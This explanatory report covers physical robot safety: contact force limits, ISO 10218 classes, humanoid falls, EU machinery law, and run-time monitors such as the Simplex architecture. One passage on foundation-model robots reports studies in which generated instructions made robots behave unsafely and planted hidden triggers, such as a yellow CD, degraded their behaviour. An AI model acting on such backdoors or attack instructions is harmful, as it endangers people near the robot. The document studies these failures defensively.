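The specification's values may change as better data become available. From 2015 to 2019, Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, tested over 100 people with both a pendulum and a pressure probe. It calculated separate limits for impact and for pinching, whereas the specification's impact limits are simply double the Mainz figures.

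### Free impact and clamping

The formula assumes that the body part can move away. A hand trapped between the robot arm and a workbench can't, so it behaves as if it had infinite mass, and μ becomes the robot's full effective mass. The pressure may also continue, so the lower force limit applies. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits for the back of the hand as 280 N in the first half second and 140 N after that.

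The table shows the permitted speeds for the same 15 kg arm.

| Body part | Free to move | Clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| Hand | 1.35 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| Face | 0.13 m/s | 0.06 m/s |

A free hand can tolerate a fast arm because the hand is light enough for the arm to push aside. If the hand is clamped, the arm has to move at a tenth of the speed. Zanella and colleagues criticise ISO/TS 15066 for lowering the permitted force for clamping without changing the mass in the formula. If an engineer keeps the free hand's mass of 0.6 kg, the lower force limit gives a speed of 0.67 m/s. At that speed, the model predicts a force of about 710 N on a hand that cannot move, which is five times the limit. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* applies the formula only to free impact. This would avoid the error, but clamping would have to be measured.

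An arm that can press with 200 N can clamp a person's hand with that force, even if it was moving slowly when it made contact. The worst-case command test therefore needs a limit on motor force as well as speed.

Whether the arm can clamp anyone depends on its surroundings. Moving a bench so that the arm cannot trap a hand against it would raise the permitted speed for hands from 0.13 to 1.35 m/s without any change to the robot. A mechanical stop could keep the arm below head height, so it could hit someone's face only if they bent down.

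### Lighter arms and padding

If the arm has 8 kg of moving parts and carries 1 kg, its effective mass falls from 15 to 5 kg, and the permitted speed against a free chest rises from 0.54 to 0.84 m/s. Against a free hand, the permitted speed rises by only about 4 per cent, because the reduced mass μ is already close to the hand's 0.6 kg.

Padding works by making the contact less stiff. A pad as stiff as the chest halves the contact stiffness, which raises the 15 kg arm's permitted speed from 0.54 to 0.76 m/s. Because a hand is three times as stiff as the chest, the same pad cuts the contact stiffness there to a quarter and doubles the permitted speed. But the pad must be thick enough to compress by 11 mm at 280 N without becoming hard, and it must stay on the robot.

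The rule of counting half the moving mass is crude, because an arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the impact. Zanella and colleagues used the effective mass in each posture to calculate speed limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm. The average permitted speed was about 1.5 m/s for impacts with a chest that is free to move back, compared with 0.9 m/s under the half-mass rule. In other postures, the rule can underestimate the mass and permit too high a speed.

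A robot has to move even more slowly if it can't tell which part of the body it might hit, or whether that part could be clamped. It then has to assume it could clamp someone's face, which limits the Panda to 0.1 m/s everywhere. Zanella and colleagues say that most industrial installations lack the sensing to avoid this assumption, partly because the technology is immature and partly because small firms prefer cheaper systems.

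Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi proposed reducing the effective mass by software. Their controller drives the motors so that the arm yields to a push as a lighter arm would, and in simulation this let it move faster within the limits. But the contact model leaves very little time. The force peaks after

(π/2) × √(μ/k),

which is 33 milliseconds for the 15 kg arm hitting a free chest and 4 milliseconds for a free hand. If the software fails or reacts late, the person feels the arm's real mass.

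### A speed limit enforced by software

Many arms that people work beside can move much faster than these limits. Suppose the 15 kg arm's motors can drive it at 2 m/s. At that speed it would hit a free chest with about 1,040 N, nearly four times the limit. A safety function keeps it at 0.54 m/s by measuring the joints' movement, calculating the speed and cutting power to the motors if the arm goes too fast. The arm fails the worst-case command test, and its safety near people depends on how reliable that function is.

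The usual name for these machines, "collaborative robot" or "cobot", obscures this. Zanella and colleagues warn that people believe cobots are safe by design and then fit inadequate controls. Light links and rounded edges reduce the force of a blow but are seldom enough without the speed limit.

Another common function stops the arm when it touches something, which can be detected from an unexpected change in motor current. This protects well against continued squeezing but less well against the first impact, because a heavy arm can hardly stop within 4 milliseconds.

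### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool. The new edition, published in February 2025, moved the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2. It also dropped the term "collaborative robot". According to BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 1, a manufacturer or integrator can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot. (An integrator is the company that builds a robot into a workstation.)

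The 2011 edition required performance level d and a two-channel design for safety functions in general. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 now lists the functions one by one, each with a default level. Examples are:

- emergency stop: mandatory, PL c
- protective stop, which acts when a sensor or guard detects someone: mandatory, PL d
- reduced speed of at most 0.25 m/s: mandatory, PL d

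A designer may choose another level, but only after a fuller risk assessment. On 7 September 2026, the European Union listed both parts as harmonised standards, so a manufacturer that follows them can presume that its robot meets the legal requirements they cover.

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reports that the final draft of Part 2 treated any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe in a reduced-speed mode. The contact model does not support that for every arm, because the 15 kg arm has to stay at or below 0.13 m/s to meet the limit for a face or a clamped hand.

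The new edition also divides robots into two classes. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025), a paper from Italy's workplace insurance institute, sets out the conditions for Class I. The arm's moving parts may weigh at most 10 kg, and it must be able to move no faster than 0.25 m/s and press with no more than 50 N. The manufacturer has to establish these values from what the arm can do "without being limited by robot or safety functions", which is close to the worst-case command test. An arm that meets the conditions needs only PL b for its safety functions, and a single channel without monitoring can be enough for that level.

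The 50 N limit is below the level at which pain begins anywhere on the body. Ferraro and colleagues think it refers to sustained clamping, although the standard doesn't define the term clearly. The first blow can exceed 50 N. Under the half-mass rule, an unloaded arm at the mass and speed limits has an effective mass of 5 kg. The contact model then gives 83 N on a free chest, well within the chest limit, but 105 N on a free face, above the face limit of 65 N. The half-mass rule may overstate these forces, but a Class I label should not replace a check for blows to the head.

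Few existing arms are likely to qualify. IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to fall into Class II, which has the stricter requirements. Even the Panda is slightly too heavy, with about 11 kg of moving parts, going by the effective mass that Zanella and colleagues give.

### What weak and compliant arms give up

The force limit restricts what an arm can lift. A motor strong enough to hold up a weight W at the end of the arm can also push down with force W, and gravity adds another W. To stay within 50 N, the load and the arm's own weight, measured at its end, must total no more than 25 N, the weight of about 2.5 kg. A spring or counterweight can support the arm's own weight, allowing a heavier load, but it adds to the moving mass.

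At the speed limit of 0.25 m/s, carrying a part 75 cm takes at least three seconds, compared with less than a second at 1 m/s. In the commentary *Changes to ISO 10218*, Taczała (2025), a product manager at the robot maker Mitsubishi Electric, expects Class I arms to handle test tubes, assemble electronics, sort light goods and teach students. He rules them out for much of car manufacturing, metalworking and furniture making. He also notes that many cobots already work behind barriers, where their relatively low speed is a disadvantage with no safety benefit.

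Engineers can also put a spring between the motor and the moving link. Gears multiply the rotor's inertia at the joint by the square of the gear ratio. With a gear ratio of 100, a rotor with a moment of inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² adds 1 kg·m² at the joint, and someone hit by the arm 70 cm from the joint feels that as an extra 2 kg. A soft spring isolates the link from the motor in the first instant of the blow, so the person feels mainly the link.

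The spring makes the arm less precise. If it turns through one radian for every 1,000 newton-metres, a 2 kg load held 70 cm from the joint makes the end of the arm sag by about 1 cm. A controller that measures the sag can correct it, but the arm still tends to vibrate when it starts and stops.

A spring can also store energy. If the motor winds this one to 100 newton-metres while the arm is pressing against a fixed object, the spring holds 5 J, three times the energy the earlier calculation allowed for the chest. If the arm then slips off the object, it can jump forward faster than the motor could drive it. The worst-case command for a compliant arm is therefore a sequence of pressing hard and then letting go, so designers have to limit how far the spring can wind.

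### The tool in the robot's hand

At a US robot safety conference in 2016, Roberta Nelson Shea of the cobot maker Universal Robots asked whether a "wimpy", inherently safe robot would still be acceptable if it were handling a knife (Control Design, *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*). Under the contact limits, it probably would not be. They restrict pressure as well as force, because the same force does more harm on a smaller area, such as the edge of a blade. DGUV (2019), the German accident insurers' association, describes the relationship between permitted force and contact area as a curve, with force rising in proportion to area for small contacts.

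Class I allows 50 N on a test surface of half a square centimetre, or 100 N/cm². If an arm pressed 2 cm of a blunt knife edge, 0.1 mm wide, against someone's skin with the same force, the pressure would be 2,500 N/cm². No reasonable reduction in motor force would make that safe, so the designer has to cover the blade or keep people away from it. A spring-loaded sheath that exposes the blade only when the tool presses on the workpiece would be a passive protection, provided a person's arm could not also push the sheath back.

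Dangerous tools also reduce the value of the concession on safety functions. Suppose an integrator fits a Class I arm, whose protective stop is rated PL b, with a tool whose own stop is rated PL c. Ferraro and colleagues explain that if the two stops work in series as one function, the combination can be rated no higher than PL b unless the integrator has better failure data. For a dangerous tool, the integrator may have to add a separate stopping function, which would cancel part of the saving from buying a weak arm.

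### The Mantis MR-1

An alternative to keeping contact gentle is to let the arm move at full industrial speed and rely on sensing people in time. In February 2026, the American company Mantis Robotics announced that its MR-1 was the first fast, fenceless industrial arm to be certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849. The company's *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) gives a top speed of 10 m/s, a payload of 5 kg and a reach of 90 cm. Built-in sensors detect nearby objects, and the arm adjusts its speed accordingly. The company says the arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to PL d, and names the Finnish subsidiary of the testing company SGS as the certifier.

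A 5 kg load moving at 10 m/s carries 250 J, about 160 times the energy that goes into the chest at the limit in the earlier example. The sensors therefore have to detect a person before contact. Suppose the system needs 0.1 seconds to detect someone and 0.2 seconds to stop the arm from full speed. The arm would travel 1 m before braking and another 1 m while braking, and this 2 m total is more than its whole reach. It therefore has to start slowing while the person is still outside its reach. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers about half a metre in those 0.3 seconds, so the sensors would have to detect them at least 1.4 m from the base. The company's announcement gives no detection distances or stopping times to check this calculation against.

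The arm's reach is a design limit, since the arm cannot touch anyone standing farther away than 90 cm plus the length of the tool. But if the gripper opened at the wrong moment, the arm could throw a part much farther.

PL d allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours. If 1,000 such arms each ran for 4,000 hours a year, any one safety function could fail dangerously up to four times a year across the fleet. A failure would hurt someone only if a person were within reach at the time. A slow, weak arm might then cause a bruise, but one moving at 10 m/s could kill. The certificate is valuable evidence that the electronics meet the standard, but it covers Part 1, and the integrator still has to assess the workstation, tool and load under Part 2.

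### Robots controlled by foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large neural network trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In a robot, it can work out movements from camera images and a spoken instruction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control in the Era of Foundation Model-enabled Robotics* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to prevent such robots from hurting people. Most of the physical measures it lists, such as elastic joints, soft materials and limits on speed and torque, come from older robots. The survey finds that much work remains on physical contact with people.

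The results so far mostly concern how the models fail. Kojima and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which automatically generated instructions frequently made leading models fail or behave unsafely. Other researchers planted hidden triggers in models, so that seeing an ordinary object such as a yellow CD degraded the robot's behaviour. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of over 500 papers on attacks and defences, still lists trustworthy interaction with people among the overlooked problems.

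A limit on contact can still work when the AI model is confused or sabotaged. If a separate safety controller holds the arm to 0.54 m/s, the model can at worst hit someone's chest at that speed. The model doesn't need to be part of the safety function, and retraining it doesn't change the calculation.

Zanella and colleagues describe a related method that limits the energy the controller can put into the arm. The software deducts this energy from a budget called an *energy tank*. When the tank is empty, the controller can add no more energy. In one study, a controller trained by trial and error learned to do its task within such a budget. The designer has to set the budget according to the contact limits, because a very large one still satisfies the mathematical proof of stability but allows a dangerous blow. The tank is also software, so it needs the same evidence of reliability as a speed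 limit.

The standard's focus on applications is harder to maintain when a foundation model controls the robot. An integrator calculates the permitted speed for a known tool, load and workstation. A robot that can follow any instruction may pick up a sponge in one minute and a kitchen knife in the next, and the permitted force for each is very different. ISO 10218 also covers only workplaces that exclude the public and whose operators are working adults. The Mainz measurements came from healthy adults too, so they are a poor guide to safe limits for a child or a frail person at home.

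The manufacturer could physically limit which tools the robot can hold. A suction gripper that only holds broad, flat surfaces cannot pick up a knife by its handle, whatever command the model sends. But it couldn't hold a mop or a toothbrush either, so it would rule out much of the work people want a general-purpose robot to do.

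## Humanoid robots, which fall when power is cut

Cutting the power makes most industrial robot arms safe, because brakes clamp the joints and hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot stays up only while its motors keep correcting its balance. If someone presses an emergency stop that simply cuts the power, a standing robot falls and can land on whatever is next to it. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid could "fall over and crush you".

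Brakes on the joints would not reliably prevent a fall. If an 80 kg robot stood still with its joints locked and its centre of mass 12 cm behind its toes, a steady forward push of 67 newtons at a height of 1.4 m would tip it over. That force is about the weight of a 7 kg bag. If the brakes lock in mid-stride, the robot may fall without a push.

A humanoid robot can stay sitting or kneeling without power, so it has a safe state with the power off. To reach that state from standing, it needs its battery, motors and software to keep working for a second or two. Its protection therefore has to keep most of the robot running, whereas the trip on the water tank and the interlocks on the Therac-20 only had to switch something off.

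### How hard a falling robot hits

When the 80 kg robot topples and its centre of mass drops 0.9 m, gravity releases

mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 = 706 J.

How much of that energy reaches a bystander depends mainly on where the person is. If we model the robot as a stiff, uniform rod of height L = 1.8 m that pivots about its feet, then after tipping by an angle θ it has gained mgh(1 − cos θ) of kinetic energy, and its head is moving at √(3gL(1 − cos θ)).

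| Distance from the robot's feet | Where the robot's head hits | Energy gained | Speed of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 1.7 m up, the head of a standing adult | 40 J | 1.7 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 1.3 m up, the chest of a standing adult | 180 J | 3.7 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m up, the face of a kneeling adult | 316 J | 4.9 m/s |
| 1.8 m | The floor | 706 J | 7.3 m/s |

The robot hits a person standing close to it early in its fall, but it hits someone kneeling 1.5 m away with nearly eight times as much energy. The top of a falling rod hits with a third of the rod's mass, here 27 kg. If the person's chest is free to move back, the contact model for robot arms predicts that 60 per cent of the energy goes into compressing it. At 1.2 m that is 108 J, with a force of about 2,300 newtons, over eight times the limit. The model is meant for much gentler contact, so these figures are only a rough guide.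 The robot's head exceeds the speed the model permits once the robot has tipped just 5 degrees. If the robot comes to rest on the person, it can keep pressing with up to its full weight of 785 newtons.

A real robot usually bends at the knees and hips as it falls, which slows its head somewhat, but many humanoids are heavier. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* says that Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall. If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall releases about 1,140 J. A 22.7 kg load, the most it can lift repeatedly, would add 490 J if held at the robot's full reach of 2.2 m.

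The robot also takes time to fall. A rod that starts 1 degree off vertical takes about 1.8 seconds to reach the floor, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.9 m in that time. A person can therefore be nearly 5 m away when the robot loses power and still be under it when it lands.

### The incidents of 2026

Makers told the Wall Street Journal in mid-2026 that they knew of no humanoid that had seriously hurt or killed anyone. The filmed mishaps are mostly kicks and uncontrolled movements. The newspaper mentions a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, a Romanian report that cites Reuters, describes a demonstration in China in which a robot kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. In a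 shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a robot, which then moved towards him making kicking movements until staff stopped it. Adevărul notes that the film does not prove the robot chose to attack. The cause could have been its programming, its contact sensors or a person operating it remotely.

Landymore (2026) reported in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* that in August, a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall and fell on its back in a shower of sparks. The crash damaged only the robot, but a damaged battery can start a fire.

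Cutting the power would have ended any of the kicks, but it would also have dropped the robot beside the person it had just kicked. If the only stop button was on the developer's remote, he lost it with the first kick. We can't tell from these films how often such things happen, because nobody has counted the hours the robots ran without trouble. The number of robots is growing fast, though. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, China made over 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. The proposed standard mostly concerns privacy and emotional dependence.

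### Changing the body

Designers have tried to make the fall less harmful, to prevent it, or to keep people away from it.

| Response | Kind of safety | Evidence beyond the maker's word |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight and height | Design limit on the energy of a fall | Scales and a tape measure |
| Soft covering | Passive protection | Research on soft robots; impact tests needed for each model |
| Tendon-driven limbs | Design limit on a limb's mass, not on the fall | Same |
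| Wide wheeled base | Design limit within a certain load and slope | Calculation and a tilt test |
| Collapse onto the robot's own footprint | Added protection if software controls it | None cited by the maker |
| Controlled descent | Added protection | Film of it working, but no failure rate |
| Fence | Passive protection | Long use with industrial robots |
| Sensors that keep robot and people apart | Added protection | None yet from work without fences |
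| Separate safety computer | Added protection | A reliability rating, if an outside body confirms it |

Making the robot smaller is the most dependable of these. If every dimension shrinks in proportion, mass decreases with the cube of height and the energy of a fall with the fourth power. A 1.2 m robot with the same build as the example would weigh 24 kg and release 139 J, and a 0.9 m one would weigh 10 kg and release 44 J. But robots that size can't reach high shelves or lift heavy boxes, and makers of warehouse humanoids are building heavier ones. The Wall Street Journal found some models approaching 200 pounds (91 kg), and Digit 5 weighs well over that.

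In a tendon-driven robot, motors in the trunk pull the limbs by cables. This makes the arms and legs lighter and a kick less energetic, but a fall releases as much energy as before, or more if the motors sit higher up. Springy padding would have to compress by 77 cm to limit the force of the 108 J blow from the example to 280 newtons. A few centimetres of padding may prevent a fracture, but cannot bring the fall of an adult-sized robot within the limits for contact with robot arms. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that compliant mechanisms and control methods for handling falls were active research topics, while safety standards lagged behind the technology.

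Some makers use a wheeled base instead of legs. Dexmate, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, puts the battery and electronics in the base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall." That is a reasonable claim about power cuts, and an outsider can check it. Suppose a 100 kg robot has its centre of mass 40 cm above the floor and 30 cm inside the edge of the base. It can lean 37 degrees before it tips. If raising its arms lifts the centre of mass to 80 cm, it can lean only 21 degrees, and a load of more than 30 kg held 1 m beyond the edge would tip it on a level floor. The worst command for such a robot is therefore to lift something heavy, reach out and brake hard on a slope, and the designer has to show that the motors are too weak to tip it that way. Robots that balance on two wheels still fall when they lose power. Wheeled bases of this kind also cannot climb an ordinary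 staircase, which is one reason to build robots with legs.

Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot that weighs 80 kg, like the one in the example. Its founder, David Reger, says that if a knee stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The idea is sound, because a robot that falls straight down does not hit someone standing a metre away, although it could still crush a foot. But Reger offers no evidence beyond this description. A knee that stops responding may also be stuck straight, propping up one side and tipping the robot towards the other. The case would be more convincing if the joints folded inwards under gravity whenever they lost power, because the collapse would then not depend on software.

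### Digit's controlled descent

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* gives the most detailed published history of these attempts. The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but found that the robot fell whenever it lost communication with the controller. Agility next moved the controller on board and added a *category 1 stop*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025) explains that such a stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. The onboard controller's safety functions meet PL d, the level that ISO 10218 sets for most of a robot arm's protective stops.

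Even so, every Digit that Agility had sent to customers up to then worked behind a physical barrier. In September 2026 the company presented Digit 5, which it designed to work without one. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, argued that a warehouse cannot take 150 robots if each needs its own plexiglass walls (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Digit 5 detects people with cameras and other sensors, then walks around them, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a company video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

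If a robot sits down before someone reaches it, it has little height left to fall from, so a power cut then does no harm. But it has to start early enough. If detection takes 0.2 seconds and the descent 2 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.5 m in that time. The robot therefore has to see the person at least 5.3 m away to be down before they come within its falling distance, and at a blind corner it may not get that much warning. Sitting down also requires a working battery and sound legs, so it can't protect people if a hip joint breaks.

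Agility has logged more than 65,000 hours of operation at nine sites. Even if no dangerous failures occurred, the 3/n rule would only support a claim of fewer than about one per 22,000 hours, whereas PL d requires fewer than one per million hours. The hours also come from earlier models working behind barriers, so they don't show how well Digit 5 detects people. Customers are expected to get early access in the first half of 2027. Until then, the case for Digit 5 depends on the company's design and its own tests.

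The safety computer may not be fully independent of the computer that controls the robot's ordinary functions. Digit 5 detects people using an Nvidia computer intended for safety uses, and a separate controller triggers the response. Nvidia's Amit Goel told the Wall Street Journal that the "safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". This communication lets a robot slow down when a simple safety shutdown would have stopped it, but it also gives a single fault more ways to affect both computers. A high safety rating for the safety computer shows that it will send the command to sit, but doesn't show that the legs can carry it out.

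### ISO 25785-1

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that fall over when they lose power. According to *ISO/NP 25785-1*, BSI's notice of a proposal for one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not apply in industry.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with *actively controlled stability*. ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and so could become unstable without power. The definition does not use the word "humanoid", and it includes four-legged and wheeled robots that balance this way. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea that the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is.

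In mid-2026 the document was a committee draft, the stage at which committee members comment on the text. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported in September that the committee was still reviewing it and that national members would vote later. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and Franklin expected publication around May 2028. A second part, on installing the robots in a workplace, will follow.

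The scope excludes homes, places open to the public, and robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls. It would therefore exclude the restaurant, the shop in Saratov and the stage performance. An international standard for walking service robots appeared in 2026. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes it as testing how well they cope with stairs, slopes and obstacles, so a robot could do well in those tests and still fall on someone when its battery fails.

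Meanwhile, makers can have individual safety functions rated under ISO 13849 and assess the rest of the robot under the general method of ISO 12100. Agility is also helping to write an American technical report on the same class of robots, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, and an international specification on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Agility expects Digit 5 to carry a CE mark, which is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules. For most machinery, no outside body has to check that declaration, so the mark alone would not be independent evidence that the robot meets them.

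### The EU Machinery Regulation

Those EU rules will change in January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. The original text said it would apply from 14 January, but a correction moved the date, which EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* now gives as 20 January. Machines that manufacturers place on the market before then must meet the old directive.

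Baker McKenzie, a law firm, notes that manufacturers can still assess most machinery themselves. For six categories, they must use a *notified body*, an independent organisation approved by a member state. Four of the six cover machines with familiar mechanical hazards, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists the other two as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For a machine with a built-in system, the manufacturer must use a notified body only for that system.

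These entries therefore cover a network only if it ensures a safety function, however powerful the robot is. A network that only plans the robot's steps or decides how to grip a box is not covered, but one that detects people and triggers the stop might be. Digit 5 uses what Agility calls AI algorithms for that purpose, so the company may well need a notified body before it can sell the robot in Europe.

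Robots that work without fences also face a legal difficulty. In April 2026, France told a European Commission expert group that the draft revision of ISO 12100 conflicts with the Regulation (*10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery*, 2026). The draft would allow other protections where fixed or interlocked guards are impractical, but France reads the Regulation as requiring physical barriers. Some attendees thought guards should not be the only acceptable solution, and the group agreed that the draft needed to match the law better.

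### What the 2026 omnibus changed

Machinery with learned safety functions was also due to come under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Because the Act listed machinery in Section A of its first annex, its duties for high-risk AI would apply directly, on top of the machinery rules. In *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE asked the EU to apply AI requirements to machinery through the machinery rules instead.

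The EU largely agreed. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July and moved machinery to Section B of the annex (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that some of the AI Act's obligations no longer apply to these products and that the Commission must adopt additional rules for them. The digital rights group EDRi, in *AI Omnibus deal*, criticised the move for pushing AI in machinery away from the Act's general rules. How much protection is lost depends on the rules the Commission writes. The requirement for a notified body comes from the Machinery Regulation itself.

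The omnibus also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. According to ERTICO's *Digital omnibus on AI enters into force*, the definition now excludes systems that serve only convenience, performance or general assistance.

### Models frozen after training

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". A controller that keeps adjusting its weights while it works clearly qualifies, but manufacturers usually train a network, test it and ship it with fixed weights. The rule covers nearly every learned safety function if such networks count, and very few if they don't.

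The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that systems that stop learning before they are sold still count, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the training itself. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it gains from a broad reading, but its argument has merit. A frozen network can encounter a situation missing from its training data just as easily as one that is still learning.

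The wording fits the narrow reading better, because legislators would not have needed to add "self-evolving" if they had meant all machine learning. A frozen network also has a practical advantage, because an engineer can test the same version that every customer receives. That advantage shrinks if the manufacturer retrains the network on data from customers' robots and sends out a new version every month, since the network's behaviour then evolves in steps.

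Official guidance has not settled whether a manufacturer needs a notified body when a safety function uses a frozen network. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission released the first four chapters of its guide in autumn 2026, while the editors still disagreed about the chapter on AI safety functions. The Commission's guide will not be binding, so until a court decides, a manufacturer that goes without a notified body takes a legal risk.

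A manufacturer can avoid the risk and the fee by keeping machine learning out of its safety functions. In many machines that is good engineering, because a simple distance sensor and a few lines of conventional code are easier to check than a neural network. Limits built into the design look better still, because a robot too light to injure anyone needs no safety function for its falls. But the incentive can also reduce safety. A learned detector may recognise a kneeling person whom a simple scanner at knee height mistakes for a box. The manufacturer might leave the detector out, or install it as a convenience feature that nobody assesses.

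Balance is harder to separate from the safety functions. Suppose a learned walking controller falls once in 1,000 hours. A warehouse with 150 robots that each work 20 hours a day would have three falls a day. If somebody is within reach 1 per cent of the time, a robot falls on a person about once a month. Since a fall puts people at risk, keeping the robot upright seems to be a safety function. The manufacturer could reply that balance is part of normal operation and that only the controlled descent is a safety function. It would then have to show that a conventional program can take over in mid-stride, from any posture the learned controller leaves the robot in, and get it to the floor without hitting anyone.

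## Learned controllers behind a separate monitor

If a walking robot loses its footing under a learned controller, a conventional program has to take over in mid-stride. Engineers have studied handovers like this since the 1990s and call the general method *run-time assurance*. A monitor checks what the controller does while it runs and takes control away from it when necessary, rather than relying on a proof in advance that the controller is safe. The controller can then be a neural network that nobody fully understands, as long as the parts around it are simple enough to verify.

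### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It has four parts:

- an unverified controller, which performs best but could send any command;
- a verified fallback, a plainer controller that can bring the machine to safety from a known set of states, called the *recoverable set*;
- a monitor, which works out from trusted sensors whether the machine will stay in that set;
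- a switch, which decides whose commands reach the motors.

They go through the same steps in every control cycle, which may last a tenth of a second:

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the machine could be at the end of the cycle if it carried out that command.
3. If the fallback could still recover from there, the switch lets the command through.
4. If not, the fallback takes over and keeps control until the machine is well inside the recoverable set.

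The monitor has to look ahead in step 2 because the fallback may not be able to save the machine once it has left the recoverable set.

The standards body ASTM International issued a practice of this kind for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, explain that the 2021 edition offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time, for functions that are complex or that nobody has verified. Rune Winther and Rune Fredriksen, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, list three claims that engineers must support if no other safety function stands behind the arrangement:

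- The monitor notices when the machine goes outside its defined bounds, and hands over before the state becomes unsafe.
- The fallback can avoid an unsafe state from that point on.
- Neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the fallback fail.

The Therac-25 lacked the independence that the last claim requires. None of the claims depends on how the learned controller works, so the proof still holds after retraining. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the controller could even keep learning while in service. But a retrained controller may make more mistakes, and the monitor then has to act more often.

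### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters follows this pattern, except that the unverified controller is the pilot. The system repeatedly predicts the path of an emergency pull-up and compares it with a stored terrain map. If waiting any longer would bring that path too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who black out in a hard turn or lose track of the ground while watching a target.

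The system entered service in 2014, and the Air Force credits it with saving several aircraft and their pilots. These saves are good evidence that the fallback works in real emergencies. They are weaker evidence of its reliability, which also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent and how often it took over unnecessarily.

The system can wait until the last moment only because the aircraft can turn upwards so sharply. An aircraft that dives at an angle θ and speed v, and pulls up with a net acceleration a, loses a height of about

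(v²/a) × (1 − cos θ).

In a 45-degree dive at 250 m/s, an aircraft that pulls up at 5 g has a net 4 g after gravity and loses about 470 m before levelling off. If its wings could withstand only 3 g, it would lose about 930 m, and the monitor would have to take over at twice the height. Pilots who fly low on purpose would then face many more unwanted takeovers.

The system also needs no machine learning to detect danger. Navigation instruments supply the aircraft's position and speed, and a map gives the fixed locations of mountains. The system cannot avoid another aircraft, or a mast built after the map was made.

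### Safety filters

A switch replaces the learned controller's command completely. A *safety filter* changes it only as much as necessary. Let x be the machine's state, u_c the command that the controller wants, and U the set of commands that the motors and brakes can physically carry out. Let h(x) be a function that is zero or positive as long as the machine can still stay safe. The filter sends the command u in U that minimises

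|u − u_c|², subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh(x).

The margin h may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it nears zero, so it never becomes negative. The constant γ sets how fast it may shrink. Control engineers call such an h a *control barrier function*. The literature review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) describes the filter as a projection because it picks the closest command that satisfies the constraints.

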